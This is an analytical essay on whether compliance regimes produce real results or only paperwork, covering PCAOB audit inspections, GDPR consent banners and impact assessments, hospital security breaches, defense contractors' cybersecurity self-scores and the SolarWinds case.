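CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) argues that auditing probably improved less than the inspection figures suggest. It calculates that chance in the selection of audits would produce a drop as large as the one in the Big Four's deficiency rate only about once in 14,000 times. If the trend since 2022 had continued, their rate would have been about 17 percent. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37 percent to 28 percent to 5 percent in two years. The PCAOB dated all four firms' reports the same day in 2025 but spread the dates over nine weeks in 2026. The post suggests that some firms may have persuaded the board to remove findings, but acknowledges that this is speculation about a confidential process.

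The calculation rules out luck but does not show whether audits improved or inspectors became more lenient. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook 2026) reports that two large US firms outside the Big Four, BDO and Grant Thornton, still had rates of 34 and 33 percent, so inspectors had not become lenient with everyone. But the Big Four have the most money to spend on better audits and the most political influence, so they would do best under either explanation. Restatements over the next few years should be better evidence, because inspectors do not control them.

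Inspections may soon depend more on the audit firms. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports that the new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to use each firm's own assessment of which clients are risky. A good assessment would lead inspectors to the worst problems sooner, but a poor one would steer them away from risks the firm had overlooked. In June 2026 the PCAOB proposed dropping a rule that would have made the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. The SEC approved an amended quality control standard in November, and it takes effect on December 15 (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

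### Why false accounts are hard to sustain

Sarbanes-Oxley controls seem to have been less symbolic, at least in the law's early years, than the employment procedures that judges accepted as signs of fairness. One likely reason is that false accounts tend to create discrepancies later. A company that records an invented sale must eventually explain why the customer has not paid. It can invent another sale to cover the first, but then it has more to explain. When a manager refuses someone a promotion because of her race, no similar discrepancy arises later to expose the decision.

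Many people also stand to gain from finding accounting errors. Shareholders who lose money can sue, and some investors bet that a company's share price will fall and then look for mistakes in its accounts. They are often better funded than an employee with a discrimination complaint, and they can start from published numbers. The auditor is less independent because the company pays its fees. Experiments in other industries have shown that this arrangement can distort what auditors report.

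Personal liability probably matters less than the threat of prison suggests. Section 906 punishes only executives who knew that a report broke the rules, which gives them a reason to avoid learning about problems. The penalties Rice and colleagues studied also fell more heavily on companies that had admitted weaknesses. A newer rule avoids both problems. Since late 2023, US stock exchanges have required listed companies to recover certain bonuses from executives after a restatement, even if the executives did nothing wrong. Those bonuses therefore depend on whether the accounts were right, regardless of how well the company documented its controls.

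No study has separated the effects of these pressures, because the same companies face all of them at once. The SEC's proposal of May 2026 could help researchers do so. It would exempt 1,596 companies from auditor attestation, about 60 percent of those that now need it, but would still require the executives' certificates and management's own assessment. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who opposes the plan in its present form, notes that the exempt companies would initially include GE Vernova, a maker of power equipment with $144 billion of shares held by outsiders. If the exempt companies' accounts stayed accurate, the auditor's opinion on controls would look less important than the other pressures. Restatements that could show otherwise would take several years to appear.

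## The GDPR: privacy officers, impact assessments and consent banners

A company may have to correct false accounts in public, but it often doesn't have to disclose that it misused its customers' data, and the customers may never find out. Some uses of personal data are visible from outside, however, because anyone can visit a website and record which tracking files it puts on their computer. The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, covers both visible and hidden uses, so researchers can compare how companies behave under the same law when outsiders can check and when they can't.

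### Which duties define a result

The Bulgarian tax agency had to defend its security measures in court under a duty that requires them to be "appropriate" without defining the word. Article 25 is similarly vague. It requires data protection "by design and by default", which means that a company must build privacy into a product from the start and, by default, use only the data it needs for each purpose. If a bakery's loyalty app asks for customers' birthdays so that it can offer them a free cake, Article 25 does not specify whether the app needs the year of birth or how long to keep it, so the engineer has to decide. European regulators' guidance advised companies to put privacy "at the forefront of product development", but Waldman (2020) complains in *Privacy Law's False Promise* that this adds little clarity.

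Other duties concern procedure. Article 35 requires a company to carry out an impact assessment before using data in a way that is likely to create a high risk for people. The company must describe its plan, explain why it needs the data, assess the risks to people's rights and list its safeguards. If the risk would still be high, the company must consult the regulator before going ahead. It does not have to publish the assessment.

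Articles 37 to 39 require some organizations to appoint a data protection officer. These organizations include public bodies and companies whose main business involves monitoring people, or handling sensitive data, on a large scale. The officer gives advice but cannot veto decisions. The organization must involve her in all data protection matters, and may not tell her how to do her job or dismiss her for doing it.

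| Duty | Kind | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate security | Outcome duty, result undefined | Little until something goes wrong |
| Data protection by design and by default | Outcome duty, result undefined | A product's default settings |
| Ability to demonstrate compliance | Process duty | Usually nothing |
| Impact assessment | Process duty | Usually nothing |
| Data protection officer | Process duty | The officer's contact details |
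| Valid consent | Rule about conduct | The banner, and what the site loads before and after a choice |
| Access to one's own data, normally within a month | Rule about conduct | Whether an answer arrives and, in part, whether it is complete |

For a large company, the maximum fine is 4 percent of worldwide annual revenue for breaking the law's basic principles or violating people's rights, and 2 percent for failures involving design, impact assessments or privacy officers. The law thus treats a missing assessment as less serious than an unlawful use of data, but a missing assessment is much easier to prove.

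### How risks to people became risks to the company

To find out what companies did with these duties, Waldman went to privacy industry conferences between 2017 and 2019 and interviewed privacy professionals from technology, aerospace, retail, finance and travel companies. He also surveyed and interviewed people at technology companies and their suppliers, watched demonstrations of compliance software, and drew on twenty months of interviews with engineers, lawyers and privacy staff.

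The GDPR addresses risks to the people whose data a company uses, as the professionals Waldman asked about this knew. But a deputy general counsel told him that many programs he had seen dealt with risks to the organization, such as fines, lawsuits and bad publicity. Eleven of thirteen compliance professionals agreed with an executive who said, "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us". Edelman found this kind of managerialization in employment law.

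Waldman accepts that talking about the company's risk can get executives to take privacy seriously, especially when the company could be fined 4 percent of its revenue. But the company's risk and the customer's can differ most where harm is hardest to see. Suppose a shop infers from purchases which customers are pregnant and sells the list to advertisers. A customer whose family finds out from an advertisement may suffer a great deal. If she can't trace the advertisement to the shop, the shop's own risk is small, and it could accurately report a low risk in an assessment written from its own point of view.

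Engineers inside the companies often received legal duties as checklists. A former Google employee remembered a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". Three interviewees felt that the privacy team did not really want to get in the way of new designs.

Outside suppliers sold checklists too. A trade association's directory of privacy technology vendors grew from 51 companies in 2017 to 192 in 2018. Waldman reported on ProMarket, a University of Chicago blog, that almost 72 percent of vendors at some point presented their products as achieving GDPR compliance in general, though most products addressed two or three of its requirements at best. One vendor, with thirteen employees and no lawyers, said its software made it easy to comply with "any data-related legislation". Software can log access requests and track deadlines, but it cannot easily determine whether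 the bakery needs a customer's year of birth.

These interviews are good evidence that such practices exist but poor evidence of how common they are, because Waldman did not draw a random sample of companies. He also says repeatedly that many privacy professionals work hard for consumers and that some companies take their structures seriously.

His evidence that regulators defer to these structures is weaker. He notes that the FTC judged data security at the marketing company ValueClick and the drug maker Eli Lilly against industry standards, and that its complaint against the online shop Toysmart mentioned a privacy seal from a private certifier, TRUSTe. But the FTC was taking action against all three companies, so neither the standards nor the seal protected them. It later took action against TRUSTe too, for failing to recheck companies every year as promised. The cases do show that an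 industry's usual practices can become the legal standard for its members. That may be harmless for encryption, where the usual method can be a good one, but worse for practices that the whole industry profits from.

Waldman also says that an impact assessment can protect a company from liability. The GDPR does not give a completed assessment that effect, although a regulator may be less inclined to investigate a company that has one. Waldman describes deference in privacy law as incomplete and still reversible. In his later article *Privacy, Practice, and Performance*, he argues that the habit has spread to legislators, because people who keep filling in assessments come to think that doing so is privacy law. Most of the more than fifty recent US privacy bills combined individual rights with the same internal procedures.

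### Assessments under FTC orders

Waldman's argument is strongest for companies that had already settled privacy cases with the FTC. The FTC often requires such a company to submit an assessment of its privacy program about every two years for as long as the settlement order lasts. An independent assessor must describe the company's controls, judge whether they are adequate and certify that they work.

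In these assessments, Waldman explains, the assessor could start from what the company's managers asserted, and the managers usually set the goals as well. An auditor would instead gather evidence and draw her own conclusions. Google's first assessment covered about six months ending in April 2012. It concluded, in words that closely followed the FTC's order, that Google had a process for identifying reasonably foreseeable privacy risks, and it cited Google's own answers to the assessor's questions as support. The public version is redacted, so the assessor may have run tests that readers can't see. But nothing in the version Waldman read would have shown whether the program worked or was only described well.

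Facebook accepted a similar order in 2011. In 2019 the FTC sued it for breaking that order, and Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion. Waldman concludes from the FTC's complaint that Facebook was able to lie routinely in its assessments because they relied on its officers' statements. He thinks the 2019 settlement repeated the mistake by allowing assessments based entirely on documents that Facebook supplied.

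The FTC described the settlement differently when it announced the new order. It said the assessor had to do its own fact-gathering, sampling and testing and could not rely primarily on management's assertions. Waldman's worry remains, because even an energetic assessor depends on the company for access to its systems. But the new terms address the weakness he identified, which suggests that the FTC had noticed it too.

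### Privacy officers with real influence

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, who also studied privacy inside companies, were more hopeful. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011) they interviewed nine chief privacy officers with reputations as leaders in the field, and later extended the work to Europe in a book. The officers regarded legal rules as a minimum. Some called themselves stewards of customers' data, and they saw their main task as keeping customers' trust.

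Bamberger and Mulligan concluded that vague law helped these officers when an active regulator enforced it. If executives cannot be sure what the FTC will consider unfair next year, they need someone who can anticipate it and who takes part in designing the company's products. With a precise rule, they could leave compliance to a junior employee with a checklist.

Their findings differ from Waldman's partly because they interviewed recognized leaders at large companies, who are probably better than the average privacy officer and have reason to describe their work favorably. Waldman also talked to engineers, who saw what became of the officers' plans. In earlier research, he had found that officers thought about privacy in terms of trust, while many engineers thought about which choices to offer users and made decisions case by case. One company could easily employ both kinds of people. In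 nearly four years of fieldwork for *Industry Unbound*, he again met earnest privacy staff, but their managers moved their budgets elsewhere, isolated their departments and placed them under people who could stifle them.

They also apply different standards of success. Bamberger and Mulligan looked at the officers' authority and how they understood their job, while Waldman looked at whether products protected their users. For example, an officer might have enough influence to persuade her company to delete customers' locations after thirty days instead of keeping them forever, but the company would still be tracking its customers.

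However, they disagree about what effect vague law actually has. Bamberger and Mulligan think it makes companies do more than the minimum, while Waldman thinks it lets companies decide what the minimum is. Both could be right under different regulators, since uncertainty about the law should worry a company only if someone is likely to enforce it. Waldman reports that the FTC, by its own count, averaged about ten privacy cases a year. A privacy officer could have pointed to the threat of an FTC case more easily at a company as prominent as Google than at an obscure one.

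Neither side's interviews can settle the question, because people were mostly describing their own work. A more informative study would take a hundred product plans that reached a privacy office, see which changed, and ask whether they would have changed anyway. Research on impact assessments has not done this. *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026), based on conversations with privacy professionals, describes the earlier evidence as persistently contradictory, with few observations from after the GDPR took effect. Researchers for one study published in 2020 held their workshop and focus groups four months before the law took effect. Eight years into the GDPR, it is still unclear how often an assessment stops or alters a project.

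### What researchers could measure from outside

Consent is easier to study. European law requires a website to get a visitor's consent before it stores tracking files, known as cookies, on her device. Many sites buy their consent pop-ups from specialized vendors. In September 2019 Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, ran a program that visited the 10,000 most popular websites in the UK and examined pop-ups from the five leading vendors. It could read them on 680 sites. Nouwens and colleagues checked three conditions:

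1. The visitor has to do something clear, such as clicking a button, before the site treats her as having consented.
2. Rejecting all tracking takes no more clicks than accepting it.
3. No optional box is ticked in advance.

Only 80 of the 680 sites, or 11.8 percent, met all three. Half had no "reject all" button, 56 percent had pre-ticked boxes, and about a third counted actions such as scrolling or visiting the site as consent. The share that complied with the law could be lower, because the program did not check other legal requirements, such as whether the text clearly explained how the site would use the data.

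All of these sites had installed a product meant to help them comply. Four of the five vendors had at least one customer that met the conditions, so their products could be set up to meet them. Many site owners may have assumed that buying the software made them compliant.

Website owners also had a reason not to examine their consent banners too closely. In an experiment with 40 people living in the United States, Nouwens and colleagues found that removing the reject button from the banner's first page raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points. At that rate, a site with a million visitors could track at least 220,000 more of them. The participants were few and mostly students, so the exact figure may not apply elsewhere, but an owner who earns money from targeted advertising would notice even a much smaller increase.

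Other researchers found much the same. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, describes an inspection of 300 consent notices on news sites that found manipulative designs in 297 of the notices. *SoK* (Birrell, Rodolitz and colleagues, 2024), a review of 270 computer science papers on privacy laws, reports estimates that between 54 and 95 percent of cookie banners fall short of the GDPR's standard for consent.

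A correct banner can also change little. Some sites set cookies before visitors choose or after they refuse. This is policy–practice decoupling, and anyone with the right software can detect it. Means–ends decoupling is harder to detect. A site could satisfy all three of Nouwens and colleagues' conditions and still collect consent from people who had no idea what they were agreeing to. The typical pop-up that listed a site's partners named 315 of them, and the descriptions, where it gave them, would have taken about half an hour to read. In the experiment, only 17 of 1,280 responses consented to a particular selection of purposes or companies.

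Tracking fell when the GDPR took effect, but Birrell and colleagues found no significant drop in the long term. One study did find that tracking companies matched their records of the same person 40 percent less, and sites became less likely to set cookies before consent. Refusing cookies also reduces their number on average, but a law that depends on people refusing will not reduce tracking much if most of them click "accept".

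Researchers have tested the right of access by requesting their own data from companies. In the studies of websites that Birrell and colleagues review, between 24 and 45 percent of sites failed to answer within 30 days. In one study, a reminder cut the failures to 20 percent, which suggests that some companies were disorganized rather than unwilling to comply. The answers were also often incomplete. Many Android apps left out types of data that researchers had seen them send from a phone.

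The access tests also show that the duty to answer requests can conflict with the duty to protect personal data. In one study, researchers asked 150 organizations for other people's data under false pretenses and obtained it from 60. An official who counted only prompt replies would have rated those 60 as compliant.

The banners do not prove that companies behave even worse where nobody can look, though that may be true. An honest reject button costs a website advertising money, while limiting which employees can open a customer file may cost very little. A company could therefore neglect its banner and still be careful with its files. The comparison with the apps' traffic is better evidence about hidden conduct, because it checks a company's account of its own data against something the company did not write.

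### What changed when regulators acted

In 2019, most of the sites Nouwens and colleagues examined made refusing consent harder than giving it. Anyone could see when a site had no reject button, so violations evidently can persist even when they are visible. Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) examined a longer period in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, using archived copies of 11,364 websites from 30 European countries. Among the 2,479 sites on which they detected a banner throughout, the share offering both "accept" and "reject" rose from 2.94 percent in September 2018 to 30.66 percent in September 2024.

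Requiring only a reject option somewhere is a weaker test than Nouwens and colleagues' three conditions, so the two sets of figures are not comparable. The software also missed many banners, including about a third of those without a reject option. The trend is more reliable than the figure for any one year, since Dimova and colleagues used the same method every year.

The share of banners with a reject option varied widely by country. In 2024, it was 61 percent in Denmark and 14 percent in Lithuania. Compliance was higher where the national regulator had published guidance on banners (a correlation of 0.62) and where it had brought more cases about cookies (0.42), although Slovakia reached 43 percent with no guidance or cases on record. These correlations do not prove that regulators caused the difference, because countries whose citizens care about privacy may have both better websites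 and busier regulators.

The timing of events in France is more persuasive. The French regulator, the CNIL, published recommendations on cookies in January 2020 and gave companies until March 2021 to comply. On December 31, 2021, it penalized Google and Meta because their sites made refusing cookies harder than accepting them. The number of French sites with a reject option rose by 16 percent by March 2022 and by a further 22 percent by September. Dimova and colleagues saw no comparable jump after the recommendations or the deadline. One of the study's authors works at the CNIL, but the archived pages are public and others can repeat the analysis.

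Companies that sell consent banners seem to have contributed little to compliance. In 2024, 55 percent of banners had a reject option among customers of one vendor, Cookiebot, compared with 13 percent among users of another product, Cookies Consent, and 27 percent among sites that had built their own banners. Compliance rose at about the same time with and without a vendor, so Dimova and colleagues attribute most of the increase to website owners. After the campaign group noyb complained in 2021 about 500 sites that used the vendor OneTrust, 42 percent of the sites fixed the problem within about three months.

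Regulators have since begun to check what the button does. In September 2025 the CNIL fined the clothing retailer Shein €150 million, partly because its website placed new cookies after visitors had clicked to refuse them. Slow procedures remain a problem in cross-border cases. The EU adopted deadlines for those investigations in late 2025, but they do not apply until April 2027.

The European Commission also wants to simplify the GDPR. In May 2025 it proposed to exempt most organizations with fewer than 750 employees from keeping records of how they use personal data, unless the use is likely to create a high risk. In November 2025 it proposed further changes in its Digital Omnibus package, including a common EU list of the situations that require an impact assessment. Small companies that keep records only to show inspectors would lose little by stopping, but a company that has never listed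 where it keeps personal data will have trouble finding a customer's data when she asks for it.

The Digital Omnibus would require sites to let people refuse consent with a single click and bar them from asking again for six months. Article 88b would let people set their preferences once in their browser, which would pass them on to every site. Dimova and colleagues, writing in June 2026 while this was still a proposal, supported the idea because it would make banners more uniform and easier to supervise. A researcher could send the same refusal to thousands of websites and record which ones tracked her anyway. California already gives certain browser signals legal force, and Birrell and colleagues report that compliance with them is low.

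## Cybersecurity: certified controls and actual breaches

Anyone can check whether a website tracks visitors who have refused cookies, but outsiders can rarely tell how well the company protects the data it holds. The company may not know either. If it knows of no breach, its defenses may be good, it may have been lucky, or intruders may have copied its files unnoticed. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) cites an estimate that only one breach in ten comes to light.

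Undetected breaches can make careful hospitals look less secure than careless ones. Suppose a group of careful hospitals has 10 breaches and detects and reports five, while an equally large group of careless hospitals has 20 but detects and reports only two. A regulator who fined hospitals for reported breaches would mostly fine the careful ones, and a hospital could reduce the number it reports by switching off its monitoring.

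### Reasonable measures, lists and certificates

The Security Rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main US law on health data, requires hospitals to take "reasonable and appropriate" security measures. Compliance does not depend on whether a breach occurs. The rule does not name any technology, so each hospital decides what suits its size and risks. Since 2021, regulators setting a penalty have had to consider whether the hospital followed recognized security practices during the previous year. The hospital has to demonstrate that it did, which gives it another reason to keep records.

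Card companies such as Visa and Mastercard chose a detailed list of security requirements instead. Their Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, first published in 2004, binds merchants through contracts with their banks. Large merchants need a formal assessment every year, while most small ones assess themselves with a questionnaire.

The US retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013. Two months later, hackers broke into its payment system and stole about 40 million card numbers. Target's detection software raised alarms, but staff decided the alarms did not need immediate follow-up. An assessor could have confirmed in September that Target owned the software, but not how staff would respond to an alarm in November.

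Verizon, which investigates card breaches, reported in 2015 that in ten years it had not found one breached company that fully complied with the standard at the time of the breach. Defenders of the standard can cite this finding, but Verizon also found that fewer than a third of companies still complied fully within a year of passing an assessment. Most breached companies would therefore have had some lapse even if the standard prevented nothing, and investigators who know a company was breached will search hard for lapses.

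The EU's NIS2 Directive requires medium-sized and large organizations in sectors such as energy, health and transport to take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures. That standard is vague, but the measures must include backups, staff training, procedures for handling incidents and a way of assessing whether the measures work. Senior managers must approve the measures and can be liable for failures. Organizations must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident. Regulators could eventually use those warnings to learn which measures fail, but only for incidents that someone notices.

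### Hospitals that bought security technology

Angst and colleagues studied why hospitals kept having breaches while buying more security technology. They followed US hospitals from 2005 to 2013, starting with 3,998 and ending with 5,882, about 80 percent of the country's hospitals. Using public lists of breaches, they counted 938 cases in which a breach affected a hospital in a given year. They measured each hospital's investment in security by counting how many technologies it had from a fixed list, which ranged from antivirus software and firewalls to encryption and iris scanners.

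No database records whether a hospital adopted its technology symbolically, for instance by buying software without training anyone to use it, so Angst and colleagues inferred this from the breaches. They assumed that there were two kinds of hospital and used a statistical model to sort them by how the chance of a breach changed over the years. They interpreted the group whose chance rose steeply as symbolic adopters, and the group whose chance stayed roughly flat after 2006 as substantive adopters.

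They then tested whether each group contained the hospitals that organization theory would predict. As predicted, symbolic adopters were more often small, old, for-profit or religious, and tended to belong to smaller hospital systems and own fewer rare technologies of other kinds. Angst and colleagues had also expected teaching hospitals to be symbolic adopters, because such hospitals would put education and research first, but found the opposite. They explained afterward that teaching and research require good computer systems.

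Surprisingly, Angst and colleagues found that hospitals with more security technology had more breaches. Across symbolic and substantive adopters, each additional technology was associated with about 40 percent higher odds of a breach in 2005. This association grew significantly stronger over time among symbolic adopters but did not change significantly among substantive adopters. Angst and colleagues concluded that symbolic adoption makes security technology less effective, and that substantive adoption prevents losses rather than improving security.

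They tested whether breaches had caused hospitals to buy technology by comparing purchases in one year with breaches in another. The results hardly changed. They suggest that well-publicized security systems may attract hackers. Better detection could also explain the association, since a hospital that buys an intrusion detection system may find breaches it would previously have missed.

The study is much weaker evidence about symbolic compliance than its labels imply. The model classified hospitals as symbolic adopters because their breaches increased, so their higher number of breaches cannot show that symbolic adoption causes breaches. The match with organization theory is independent evidence, but it is ambiguous, because a small, old hospital may have more breaches due to outdated computers and little money, even if its staff take security seriously.

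The paper's own estimates also cast doubt on its conclusion about technology. For 2013, they imply that one more technology was associated with about 70 percent higher odds of a breach among substantive adopters and about 40 percent higher odds among symbolic adopters. The association worsened over time among symbolic adopters, but at no point in the study was it worse than among substantive adopters.

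The symbolic group must also have been very small. In the model, its members were about 38 percentage points more likely than other hospitals to have a breach in 2013, yet only 2 percent of all hospitals had one that year. If the model fits the data, at most about one hospital in eighteen was a symbolic adopter. Meyer and Rowan would expect decoupling to be far more common than that among hospitals.

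Some of these hospitals may have had no breach of their own. Angst and colleagues counted a breach in a hospital system for every member hospital, because most members shared an electronic index of patients. An earlier study that did not do this found 234 hospitals with a breach between 2005 and 2010, while Angst and colleagues counted 515. They estimate that for-profit hospitals had about 80 times higher odds of being in the symbolic group. A few for-profit chains with several breaches each could produce an effect that large.

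Counting technologies reveals even less about how hospitals used them. A firewall counts as much as an iris scanner, and a system in one department counts as much as one that covers the whole hospital. A better study would measure use, such as the share of accounts that need more than a password or the time staff take to investigate an alarm. Hospitals have had to report figures of this kind for electronic health records. Under a 2009 law, they received federal payments for the records only if they showed "meaningful use", which included using them for a specified share of their work.

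### Defense contractors that graded themselves

Since the end of 2017, US defense contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information have had to meet 110 security requirements written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). At first the Department of Defense largely relied on contractors' own statements that they complied. In 2019 its inspector general reported that contractors did not consistently use required controls such as strong passwords and multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password.

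The department then began to require a score. A contractor that meets all 110 requirements scores 110, and each missed requirement lowers the score by one, three or five points, depending on how serious the gap is. The lowest possible score is −203. In January 2021 the contractor MORSECORP gave itself 104. A consultant told the company in July 2022 that its score was actually −142, but the company did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it.

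MORSECORP paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle claims under the False Claims Act. This law lets the government recover three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes false claims for payment, and people who report the fraud can receive a share. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance, so executives cannot protect themselves by avoiding bad news, though they might be able to under the criminal provision of Sarbanes-Oxley.

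| Organization | Year of settlement | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | 2022 | $9 million |
| Pennsylvania State University | 2024 | $1.25 million |
| MORSECORP | 2025 | $4.6 million |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | 2025 | $8.4 million |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | 2025 | $875,000 |

The Aerojet Rocketdyne case began with a lawsuit by the company's former cybersecurity director, who received $2.61 million of the settlement. Insiders like him can compare a company's promises with its daily work, which the department could not do by reading scores. But a handful of settlements does not show how many contractors exaggerate, because the government only learns about the contractors that somebody reports or investigates.

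The department's main answer was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it set up in 2020. Many contractors would need a certificate from an outside assessor before they could win a contract. The first phase began in November 2025 and required only self-assessments. Outside certification was due to become a general requirement on November 10, 2026, but the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, suspended that phase on July 13.

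During the suspension, contracts cannot require outside certificates, and officials must remove the requirement from existing contracts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). Contractors must still meet all 110 requirements. They assess themselves every three years and affirm each year that they still comply. The department can still check selected companies itself.

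The CMMC program had around 100 third-party assessors in May 2026, while experts thought the department needed thousands, according to Host's *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (2026). The department also said certification cost small companies too much. More than half of those who responded to its request for comments supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026).

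Costs may also have been high because some of the companies that commented had been promising security they did not have. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a security vendor's summary of reporting by Federal News Network, describes internal reviews of 997 responses. Some respondents complained about the price of assessments, but many mentioned software licenses, specialized systems, documentation and uncertainty about which information they had to protect. A contractor that already met the requirements would not have needed to buy much before an assessment, although honest companies also pay for licenses every year.

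Even an accurate certificate would have shown only that a contractor had the required controls on the day of the assessment. More than eight years after it made all of NIST's controls mandatory, the department asked for comments on which of them "deliver meaningful risk reduction", in the words of Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*. Enforcing any controls that do little to reduce risk would have produced means–ends decoupling.

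Federal News Network reported in *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) that the department's task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps in October 2026. According to Hive Systems, the options included clearer guidance for assessors, credit for work done under other security standards, and a narrower restart of outside certification. The department had not approved any of them by the end of that month.

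### SolarWinds and its security statement

SolarWinds makes software that organizations use to manage their computer networks. In 2020 it discovered that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to its Orion product. Up to 18,000 customers had installed those updates. The SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, for fraud in October 2023.

In its fraud case against SolarWinds, the SEC compared a security statement on the company's website with internal messages and presentations, so it did not have to prove that the company's security was inadequate. SolarWinds said in the statement that it enforced strong passwords and gave employees access only to the systems they needed. According to the SEC, the internal documents showed that the company often ignored its password rules and that many employees had administrator rights they did not need. The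 alleged fraud was thus an example of policy–practice decoupling.

In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case. He let the claims about the security statement proceed because its description of passwords and access was misleading if the SEC's allegations were true. He rejected claims based on blog posts and press releases that praised the company's security in general terms, since reasonable investors would not rely on such praise.

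He also rejected the SEC's argument that poor cybersecurity violated the legal duty to maintain internal accounting controls. He reasoned that the duty concerns financial accounting, and that a password protecting a software product is not an accounting control. The SEC therefore could not use this older duty to regulate cybersecurity in general.

The remaining claims never went to trial, and no court decided whether the security statement was false. In July 2025 the two sides told the court they had reached a settlement in principle, but in November they agreed to dismiss the case permanently. SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the official notice, says the agency did so "in the exercise of its discretion". McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the agreement does not address what may have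 changed since July.

A court can punish decoupling without measuring security by comparing a company's statements with its practice, but companies can respond by writing less. A lawyer who read the 2024 ruling might advise a client to replace specific promises about passwords with general praise of its security, which would tell customers nothing. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that industry leaders also feared the case would discourage security officers from documenting vulnerabilities. These leaders had an interest in saying so, but Rice and colleagues found a similar problem in accounting, where companies that had disclosed weaknesses were more likely to face penalties later. A rule that gave companies credit for fixing the problems they record would weaken the incentive to leave problems unrecorded.

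### Which controls go with fewer breaches

The best argument for checklists is that most attackers use well-known methods. They try stolen passwords or scan the internet for computers missing the latest security fixes. A company that covers the basics can stop many of these attacks even if its managers care only about passing an audit.

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2023) reviewed studies measuring how well particular security controls work. It found that no authority collects this evidence and ranks controls by effectiveness. The most effective control across the studies was consistently attack surface management, which means finding and closing the parts of a company's systems that outsiders can reach. The second most effective was patch cadence, or how quickly a company installs security fixes.

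An outsider can partly check both by scanning a company's systems over the internet, without requesting documents. That makes them promising for regulators, but their importance may be overstated because researchers have the best data on what they can see from outside. Both authors were affiliated with Coalition, a cyber insurer that scans its customers' systems and so has a commercial interest in the result. Unlike a regulator, however, an insurer loses money if it relies on controls that do not work.

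The insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' answers to security questionnaires with their records of cyber incidents in 2023. Companies that hardened their computers, which means removing unnecessary features and unsafe settings, were more than five times less likely to have had an incident, the largest difference for any control studied. Companies that used multifactor authentication, which many insurers require, were only about 1.4 times less likely to have had one.

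That is surprising, because researchers at Microsoft found in the same year that multifactor authentication reduced the risk of account takeover by more than 99 percent. Both results can be true if companies say they use it but leave some accounts unprotected. In February 2024, hackers used a stolen password to enter Change Healthcare, a medical payments processor, through a server without multifactor authentication, although company policy required it on such servers. The breach exposed the data of about 190 million people. A questionnaire may not distinguish a company with one unprotected server from a company that protects all of them.

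A short list of controls may be easier to carry out everywhere. Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme, certifies five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, limits on access and protection against malware. According to the government, organizations with these controls make 92 percent fewer insurance claims. Much of the difference may reflect which organizations join, since a company that volunteers for a certificate probably also trains its staff and keeps backups. Marsh McLennan's comparison has the same problem. A regulator could learn more by introducing a requirement in some randomly chosen regions or industries first and comparing their insurance claims with those of the rest.

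*Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls*, by CACR, a cybersecurity research center at Indiana University, describes how the center helped design security assessments for Indiana's local governments. The center decided it could not adopt any existing standard in full. Instead it gathered systematic studies of which controls work and aimed for a standard that small organizations could meet. A town with one computer technician would probably benefit more from installing updates quickly than from writing 110 descriptions of its controls.

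Any list of required security controls becomes outdated as attackers change their methods. An insurer can revise its questions whenever a customer renews a policy, but a government usually has to change a rule or thousands of contracts. NIST published a third revision of its requirements for contractors in May 2024, but in late 2026 the Department of Defense was still enforcing the second.

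## When outside audits find the facts and when they certify paperwork

When the US Department of Defense learned that contractors were exaggerating their security, it planned to send in outside assessors. Governments often choose this remedy, but it can fail if the assessor has a reason to hide the truth, such as being paid by the contractor, or has no way to discover it.

### Checking the system instead of the result

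In *The Audit Society*, Power (1997), an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, tried to explain why auditing in Britain and North America had spread so far beyond company accounts since the early 1980s, to include medical audits, teaching audits, environmental audits and "value for money" audits of public spending. He traced this spread to political demands for accountability and control, and argued that these demands did not fit well with what auditors could do.

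An auditor who spends three days at a hospital can find out whether it has a procedure for reviewing unexpected deaths, whether the review committee meets, and whether somebody keeps minutes, but not whether its doctors make good decisions. In Power's account, auditors who cannot easily inspect performance check the organization's own system of control instead. To give them a system to check, the organization writes down objectives, sets targets and keeps records that an outsider can follow, which Power calls making things auditable. Surgeons who used to discuss a bad outcome over lunch now discuss it at a scheduled meeting and fill in a form, which may improve the discussion or replace it.

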